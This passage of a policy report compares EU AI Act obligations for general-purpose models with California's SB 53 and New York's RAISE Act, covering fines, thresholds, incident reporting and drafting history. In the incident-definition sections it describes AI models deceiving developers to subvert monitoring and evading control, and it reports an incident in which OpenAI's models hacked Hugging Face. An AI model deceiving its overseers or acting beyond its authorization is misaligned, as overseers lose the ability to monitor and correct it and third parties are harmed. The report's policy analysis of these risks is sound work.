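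*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out what such an evaluation could involve. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't watch how officials test its model. Experts working for the Commission must disclose their interests, and the Commission must look at any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

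The Commission can then request, under Article 93 of the Act, that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine. A recall would be difficult if people have already downloaded the model, because the company can't delete their copies.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative), but it leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". It can request withdrawal or recall without meeting that condition, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. Read literally, Article 93 makes safeguards harder to request than a recall. Legislators probably did not intend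 this, since a recital in the Act treats safeguards, restriction and recall together as ways of enforcing the obligations (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. This is the closest European law comes to a power to stop a release. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the Commission based the regulation on two provisions, which cover arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines, and neither mentions blocking a model.

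### The size of the fines

The Act's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a general-purpose provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The ceiling is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × annual worldwide turnover) and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore pay up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

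The Act's fines of up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million apply to banned practices, according to the compliance vendor Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. Some press reports mistakenly give 7 percent as the ceiling for breaking the rules on the most capable models.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission normally has five years from the offence to act. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A 3 percent fine would be substantial, but a company that expects a new model to earn much more than that could treat it as a cost of doing business. Losing access to the European market would be a more serious threat to such a company.

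### Older models

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of newer models had to comply from the day of release, although the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

This delay has limited effect because developers replace their best models so often that those from before August 2025 are no longer at the frontier. The Code also lets a company treat a model on the market before July 2025 as a safe point of comparison, even if that model never went through the Code's risk assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a new model scores no higher than the older one on simple benchmarks and creates no new kinds of danger, the company can skip external evaluation. This exemption suits smaller or cheaper models but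 offers little to a company releasing a model more capable than any before it.

### Whether this is only transparency

As written, European law requires more than transparency, so the claim that only transparency survived is wrong about Europe. A company could publish everything it knew about a dangerous model and still break Article 55 by failing to reduce the danger. The European Commission says providers of the most capable models have "risk management obligations". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. CSET wrote this in the month the Code came out, so it could assess what the Code asks for but not what companies would do.

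Under the Code, a company chooses the level to which it must reduce risk, but its criteria do not bind the Commission. The Commission can evaluate the model itself, reach its own view of the risk and ask for the model's withdrawal, even if the company fully followed its framework. The duty to mitigate is therefore stronger than a promise to follow one's own rules, provided that the Commission is willing to disagree with a developer about a technical judgement. If the Code is badly supervised, companies in effect only have to write down their reasons.

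The word "transparency" overstates how much the public sees. Most of the information goes to the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but the public can't tell from a list of names how safe those models are.

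Keeping the reports secret has advantages, since a full account of a model's biological abilities could help the people it is meant to stop, and companies are likely to be franker with a regulator than with their competitors. But secrecy also removes much of the pressure that makes disclosure laws work, because customers, journalists and rival companies can't easily tell whether a developer has set its limits too high or ignored a worrying test result. External evaluators can publish some of their findings, and employees can go to the authorities. Otherwise, oversight depends almost entirely on the AI Office reading the reports carefully and acting on them.

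## What the California and New York laws require

In Europe, developers send their most detailed safety reports to the AI Office. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make more information public but require much less of developers. Neither law imposes a general duty to reduce catastrophic risk or lets officials recall a dangerous model. Most of their force comes from requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves.

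### Who has to comply

SB 53 regulates "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The law doesn't cover a company that lightly adapts someone else's model, because a company must use that much computing power itself to be covered.

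SB 53's threshold for training compute is ten times the EU's, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train is presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but is not covered by SB 53.

Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a high-revenue company therefore counts as large, while a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells very little does not, however capable its model is.

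Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about the models they release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the civil penalties in the law's main chapter apply only to large developers.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. Only the legislature can change them, whereas the European Commission can adjust the EU's compute threshold itself.

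### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
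- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many cases. If a criminal directed a model through each step of a cyberattack, the second category probably wouldn't apply, because a human would be supervising the model. A fraud that cost a thousand companies $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but it would qualify only if it counted as a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

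The law also excludes risks from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its chatbot's advice on weapons by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

Critics told CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, that the definition leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination. The definition does omit these, but California deals with some everyday harms in other laws. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that Newsom signed a bill in September 2026 to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

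### The framework and the reports

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for models that cross them, and the review of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use. The subjects also include security against theft of unreleased models and the possibility that a model will get around oversight inside the company.

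SB 53 sets none of these thresholds, and it doesn't clearly require every practice on the list. For example, one of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess risk, and a developer could argue that it satisfies the requirement by explaining that it rarely uses them.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

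A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every developer must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that major companies already publish with new models, so those companies may have little extra to write.

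Developers can redact material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send that version to the state, whereas signatories of the European Code give the AI Office an unredacted framework.

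The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. A company might use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. SB 53 therefore also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The EU's AI Act is less clear than SB 53 about whether it covers models that a developer keeps in-house.

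SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

### Critical safety incidents

An event that falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident triggers no duty to report, so the wording matters. SB 53 lists four kinds:

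1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm that comes from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A loss of control over a frontier model, if it ends in someone's death or injury.
4. A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

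The first and third kinds apply only if someone is hurt. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first kind, but a signatory of the European Code would have to report it within five days. The second kind seems to require an actual catastrophe, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, although a lawyer could argue that a smaller harm is enough if it arose from a risk of that size.

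Only the fourth kind clearly covers a near miss, and it has several conditions. The model must deceive its developer, not just an outside company. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out this kind of deception. Read literally, it doesn't apply when a model evades monitoring during a test of something else, such as its hacking ability. But the developer could still say that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

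A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

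Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, but from 2027 the office must give the governor and legislature a yearly account with anonymised, aggregated information.

### Employees who see a danger

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer cannot silence or punish them for reporting a problem if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but the law does not list journalists as recipients.

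A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures every quarter to its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

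Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection. "Illusion" is too strong for the employees SB 53 does protect, but it leaves out others who might be the first to notice a problem, such as an engineer outside the safety team. That engineer could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, so the gap is widest when a company does something dangerous without breaking any rule.

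The definition of a covered employee also depends on a slightly different list of incidents. In this chapter, the theft of model weights counts if it causes property damage or loss, even if nobody is hurt. The chapter therefore protects staff who deal with that risk, although the company may not have to report the theft.

### Penalties in California

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53's main chapter. A large developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for:

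- failing to publish or submit a required document that meets the law's requirements;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

The law does not specify how to count violations. If a developer skipped a promised test on three models, a court might have to decide whether it broke the law once or three times.

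### How New York's law differs

On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that set the final version of the RAISE Act, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the main article of the original (New York State Assembly, 2026). Summaries of the earlier text therefore describe rules that never took effect, including a ban on releasing certain dangerous models.

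The new article copies much of SB 53 almost word for word. The thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk and the four kinds of critical safety incident are the same, so New York's definition has the same gaps. The two laws differ mainly in how the state supervises developers.

| | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
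| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the state office accepts |
| Registration | None | Large developers must register and pay towards the office's costs |
| Making further rules | No general power | The office can implement the Act through rules and consider new reporting duties |
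| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower chapter | Yes | No |

The reporting deadlines differ by more than their lengths suggest because they can start at different points. In California, a company might argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation is complete. In New York, the 72 hours can begin as soon as the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, under the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). If that happens on a Monday morning, the report is due on Thursday morning even if much remains unclear, though the company can correct it later.

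The state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act through its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by the local radio station WRFA. The registration portal had opened by late November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

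A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act doesn't make registration depend on officials finding the model safe. A private company must name anyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the previous five years. After a hearing, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a statement. It can also collect any share of DIGIT's costs that a developer hasn't paid.

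DIGIT's power to make rules could matter more than its power to register companies. It can consider requiring additional reports or publications, such as plans for sharing information after an incident, if these would improve safety and transparency. California would normally need a new law to do this. But the Act's specific examples all concern information, so it would be difficult to read them as permission to set a maximum level of risk or create a power to stop releases.

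New York's Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that this limit could help the Act survive a constitutional challenge over its effect on interstate commerce. The analysis also notes that the Act has no whistleblower protection. New York employees keep any rights they have under other laws, but the Act doesn't give them the internal reporting channel or the advantage in lawsuits that SB 53 provides.

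### One developer in three jurisdictions

Suppose a Californian company that had revenue of $600 million last year trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and plans to release it in California, New York and the EU in early 2027. The training compute is three times the American threshold and 30 times the European one. The company is a large developer because its revenue is above $500 million.

| What it must do | California | New York | EU |
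|---|---|---|---|
| Tell officials about itself or the model | No registration | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of DIGIT's costs | Notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will |
| Write a safety framework | Publish it and comply with it | The same, but describe the company's practices "in detail" | If it signs the Code, write one and send it to the AI Office |
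| Report on the new model | Publish a transparency report by release | The same | Keep technical documentation; if it signs the Code, send a Model Report to the AI Office |
| Control the risk | Do what its framework promises | Do what its framework promises | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risk, and secure the model adequately |
| Report on internal use | Send summaries of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services | Send summaries to DIGIT | No separate quarterly summary |
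| Report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Under the Code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In California, the developer must also notify covered employees of their rights and maintain the anonymous channel. In Europe, it also has the copyright and disclosure duties that apply to every provider. In New York, DIGIT's guidance makes the internal-use summaries due within 30 days after each quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

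The company could comply with both states' laws by publishing one framework and one transparency report, so the second law adds less work than the first. Because the laws define incidents identically, it would probably organise its response around New York's shorter deadline.

If the same company had earned $400 million, it would have been exempt from the framework duty and the risk summaries in both states. It would still have had its European duties, because the EU has no revenue threshold for this category of model.

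The maximum fines also differ greatly. In the EU, 3 percent of $600 million is $18 million. (The alternative ceiling of €15 million would be higher only if a euro cost more than $1.20.)

| Fine | Maximum | Share of annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | 0.17% | About 15 hours |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.17% | About 15 hours |
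| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 0.5% | About 44 hours |
| EU | $18 million | 3% | About 11 days |

To reach the European figure, California would need to prove 18 violations and New York seven, each deserving the maximum penalty. A year of failing to register would add $365,000 in daily penalties, or 0.06 percent of revenue.

The American penalties also matter less as companies grow, because the maximum fines don't rise with revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If complying with its framework meant delaying a profitable model by a week, the California fine alone would give it little reason to wait. A lawsuit could also hurt the company because customers and investors would learn that it had broken a safety promise, and the state could demand internal documents as evidence.

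### When the developer writes the rule

Critics of SB 53 can accept that a developer's framework is legally binding and still object that the developer decides what the framework requires. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons, and to withhold any model that fails. Another promises to "consider appropriate testing" before release. The first developer has in effect given itself an outcome duty that it could break with a single hurried release, while the second has promised so little that its promise would be hard to break. The more careful company therefore takes on more legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer language.

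A developer can also change its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient. Suppose tests on 1 March show that a model needs safeguards the company hasn't finished building. On 2 March the company removes the requirement for those safeguards from its framework, and on 3 March it releases the model. SB 53 gives the company until 1 April to publish the change and a justification. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the old framework until it published the new one, since the law requires the framework to be public. But the statute doesn't address this directly, and it sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

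The laws do require a framework to cover certain subjects, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if one omitted capability thresholds. New York's demand for detail gives officials a better basis for rejecting vague answers, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The ban on misleading statements also makes it risky for a developer to advertise strict safety while publishing a weak framework. Still, none of these provisions lets a state reject a clear and complete framework simply because it allows too much risk.

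Supporters can fairly reply that if a company breaks a specific published promise, the attorney general has to prove only what the company promised and what it did. The state doesn't need to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone suffered harm, which could take years of expert argument. Whistleblower protection makes such a case more likely, because employees can report broken promises that outsiders would never notice.

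*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from SB 53's author, presented the bill as building on a "trust, but verify" approach. Verification is the weaker half, because neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of whether a developer follows its framework. Illinois will require audits under a similar law, SB 315. Without them, a state depends on employees, incident reports and the company's own account of its work. The reply also helps only where a developer has promised something definite, so the objection still holds where the promises are vague.

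The laws might also prepare the way for stricter ones. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence that future regulation needs. SB 53 anticipates more legislation if smaller developers' models become dangerous. Over several years, legislators could compare developers' frameworks, see which tests they treat as normal and turn the best practices into requirements. They would also have California's yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowing and, from 2028, New York's annual reports, which can include recommendations for changing the RAISE Act.

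This is plausible for the frameworks, since anyone can read and compare them. It is less plausible for the incident reports. There are few frontier developers, so officials may have to leave out a lot to keep a report anonymous. The definition of an incident also excludes many of the near misses that a regulator could learn most from. A year with no reported incidents might mean that the models were safe, that nobody noticed a problem, or that the problems didn't qualify.

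OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the breach fell outside SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it. If Pho is right, an event that SB 53 didn't require anyone to report led to pressure for a stronger version of the law.

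## What was removed from the bills before they became law

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to report any theft of a model's weights, even if it hurt nobody, and any loss of control that damaged property. By September legislators had narrowed both requirements, so that developers have to report these incidents only if someone dies or is injured.

Comparing drafts is the most direct way to measure how far legislators weakened a law, but it can mislead. Sponsors sometimes include provisions they expect to trade away, and a vague ban may protect the public less than a precise duty to publish.

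### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, published an outline for a bill on frontier models in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 the following February. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised it in a July 2025 analysis of SB 53. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to:

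- write a safety protocol and secure the model against theft before training it;
- be able to shut the whole system down if the model proved dangerous;
- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and add reasonable safeguards;
- refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an outside auditor to check that it complied.

A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance, set standards for auditors and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

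If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $500 million, the fines could have reached $50 million and then $150 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an order to stop. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), this liability and the shutdown rule applied only to models that a developer directly controlled, so a company would not have had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded.

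Wiener had already softened the bill in August 2024, before the final votes, partly in response to Anthropic. He dropped the plan for a separate new agency and removed the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm or imminent threat. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. After it passed the legislature comfortably, groups including the Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom to veto it, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported.

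Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave the state senate three main reasons. First, the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it did not consider whether people used a model in risky settings or for important decisions. Third, it was not based on enough evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

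The first two reasons for the veto don't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, takes no more account of where people use a model, and exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most of its duties. If he had vetoed SB 1047 for overlooking small developers, he had even more reason to veto SB 53. The difference was that SB 53 demanded less of large developers. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, had thanked him for the veto, saying SB 1047 put California's position as the global hub of AI innovation "at tremendous risk". Newsom had opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state.

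His third reason is stronger. If evidence about a danger is limited, it makes sense to start with a law that produces more.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a working group on frontier models. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June.

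The report starts from the fact that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. It cites tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it, as a warning against letting an industry keep its research on risk to itself. It therefore says developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risk. But developers can disclose only what they know, and they may not know enough about a technology this new. So the report also calls for assessment by outsiders, who are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and have no commercial ties to it.

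To provide more information, it also recommended requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users do so voluntarily. It suggested that whistleblower protection could extend to conduct that is dangerous but legal, such as releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy.

The group thought that if legislators used a compute threshold to decide which companies to cover, it would work best as an easy first filter. It warned against thresholds based on company size because a small developer such as DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model.

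SB 53 follows this advice selectively. It adopted disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped independent audits and did not follow the warning about company size. The committee's own staff seem to have noticed the bill moving further from the report. They wrote in July that the bill contained "many aspects" of the report, but in September that it contained "some" of the recommendations.

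### SB 53 from January to September 2025

SB 53 began as a small bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener had taken both provisions from SB 1047. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none.

After the California Report came out, Wiener added the transparency duties, and at a hearing on 16 July he agreed to strengthen them further. Developers would have to publish the capability thresholds they used, state whether they could shut a model down, and tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed one of their danger thresholds. From 2030 they would also need a yearly independent audit of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The committee's staff compared having no audit to letting students grade their own exams. They chose 2030 because commenters on the California Report had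 complained that few qualified auditors existed, and they hoped a legal requirement would create a market for auditors.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved SB 53 by 10 votes to none. A new version of the bill appeared on 5 September, about a week before the final votes. The committee (2025) listed the changes in a second analysis.

| Provision | Before the September changes | After them |
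|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which a developer counts as large | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it harms people or property | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
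| A model deceiving its developer outside a test for deception | Always reportable | Reportable if it also materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Contractors who report a danger | Protected | Not protected |
| Adjusting which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice |

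According to the committee's staff analysis, legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns". The analysis doesn't match each change to the group that wanted it, but it reprints a letter from CalChamber and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The groups thanked Wiener for requiring less detail in the frameworks and for accepting summaries in the transparency reports. They still objected to the quarterly reports on internal use, a whistleblower law for a single industry and a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

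They got none of this. SB 53 includes the whistleblower chapter, the quarterly reports and the fine. It gives companies no period for correcting mistakes, although the July version allowed 30 days for minor ones. The industry's opponents in Sacramento did not give way on everything, but they conceded a lot, including the only provision that would have required an outsider to check the companies' work.

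CalChamber and its allies also complained that SB 53 now exempted small developers, and they quoted the California Report's warning about company size. They were right about the gap, though it is hard to know how seriously to take the complaint from groups that had just welcomed a lighter bill.

The idea of a revenue threshold came partly from Anthropic. When the committee added the $100 million figure in July, its staff cited a proposal the company had published nine days earlier. Anthropic then backed the bill in a letter, where it contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and wrote that the new requirements would formalise what it and others already did. Critics can reasonably quote that line as proof that the law requires nothing new. Anthropic also argued that without the law, competition would give developers growing incentives to cut back on safety work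 and disclosure, which would be a reason to pass it even if it didn't change what they do now.

More than 50 organisations registered their support in September. Some, such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, belong to the network that critics of the 2023 surge describe. The list also includes the state's federation of labour unions, a council of iron workers, the University of California, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Registering support takes little effort, and unions and parents' groups may care more about jobs or children's use of chatbots than about stolen model weights. Still, this is a wider base than the movement had in 2023.

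### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The RAISE Act began by reviving much of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a large developer could not have released a frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Justine Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 1047 had contained the same prohibition. The new bill also used SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. Its maximum fines, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, were 10 and 30 percent of $100 million. The drafters appear to have turned SB 1047's percentages into fixed sums, though the match may be a coincidence.

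The ban was the strongest duty in any American bill to pass a legislature after SB 1047. If a company's own tests showed that its new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, and the company released it anyway, the attorney general could have argued under the June bill that the release itself was illegal. Under the current law, she has to find a promise in the company's framework that it broke, a false statement or a missing report.

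The provision was weaker than it sounds. Gluck describes it as "strict liability", which usually means that a defendant is liable however careful it was. But a court would have had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, and that invites argument about how careful the developer was. The definition of critical harm also helped developers. If a criminal used the model, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the crime was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The passed bill, as Gluck summarises it, did not require officials to approve models in advance, and it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. A coalition letter reprinted in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* had warned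 of a possible approval requirement and of barriers for "upstart" developers.

Governor Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to replace it. The legislature passed the agreed changes, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a compromise that replaced much of the text with California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions.

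Hochul's stated objection was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but it was a reason to define the ban more clearly, and the amendment deleted it instead. Federal pressure may have played a part. Eight days before the signing, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, complaining of "50 discordant" state standards, and copying California was one way to reduce the differences between state laws.

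The RAISE Act's fines were cut by nine tenths, to $1 million and $3 million. The legislature still kept more than Hochul had reportedly wanted, which was a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The cut matters less than the loss of the ban, since even the original fines were small compared with the revenue of the largest developers.

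New York also narrowed its incident-reporting rule, a change that drew less notice. The June bill required a report within 72 hours of the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The event had to give "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's definitions, which cover far fewer events.

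#### Did Hochul remove the audits?

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment also removed a yearly independent audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, lists the audit among the bill's requirements too. Both firms probably relied on an older draft. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, which appears to be the one first introduced, has a section on employees and mentions audit reports. But the amendment's text from the New York State Senate specifies that it repeals a later version, print B. Gluck's comparison uses print B, and she finds no whistleblower protection there and lists no audit.

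The paragraph numbers are further evidence that the legislature itself dropped the audits before the June vote, while the bill's opponents were still campaigning against them. Before the vote, the coalition opposing the bill complained about audits in section 1421(4), but in Gluck's copy of the passed bill, that section is about reporting incidents. Hochul's changes were large, but smaller than they appear in some summaries.

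#### What New York gained

The amendment added a transparency report for each new model, summaries of risk from internal use and a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that threaten life. It also added the registration duty and the office's power to write further rules, which California lacks. The June bill had given the role to the state's homeland security division. Cooley points out that the Department of Financial Services is an active regulator with experience handling reports of cyberattacks.

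The definition of a catastrophe became wider in one respect, because the casualty threshold fell from at least 100 to more than 50. The final law also dropped some developers and added others. A company with $200 million in revenue that has spent $150 million on training would have been a large developer under the June bill but is not one now. The law does count a company with $600 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold for $90 million, which the June bill would not have done. New York also gave up its rule on distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a big one. The June bill covered such a model if it cost more than $5 million, while the final law covers it only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. Developers use distillation largely to avoid the expense of training at that scale.

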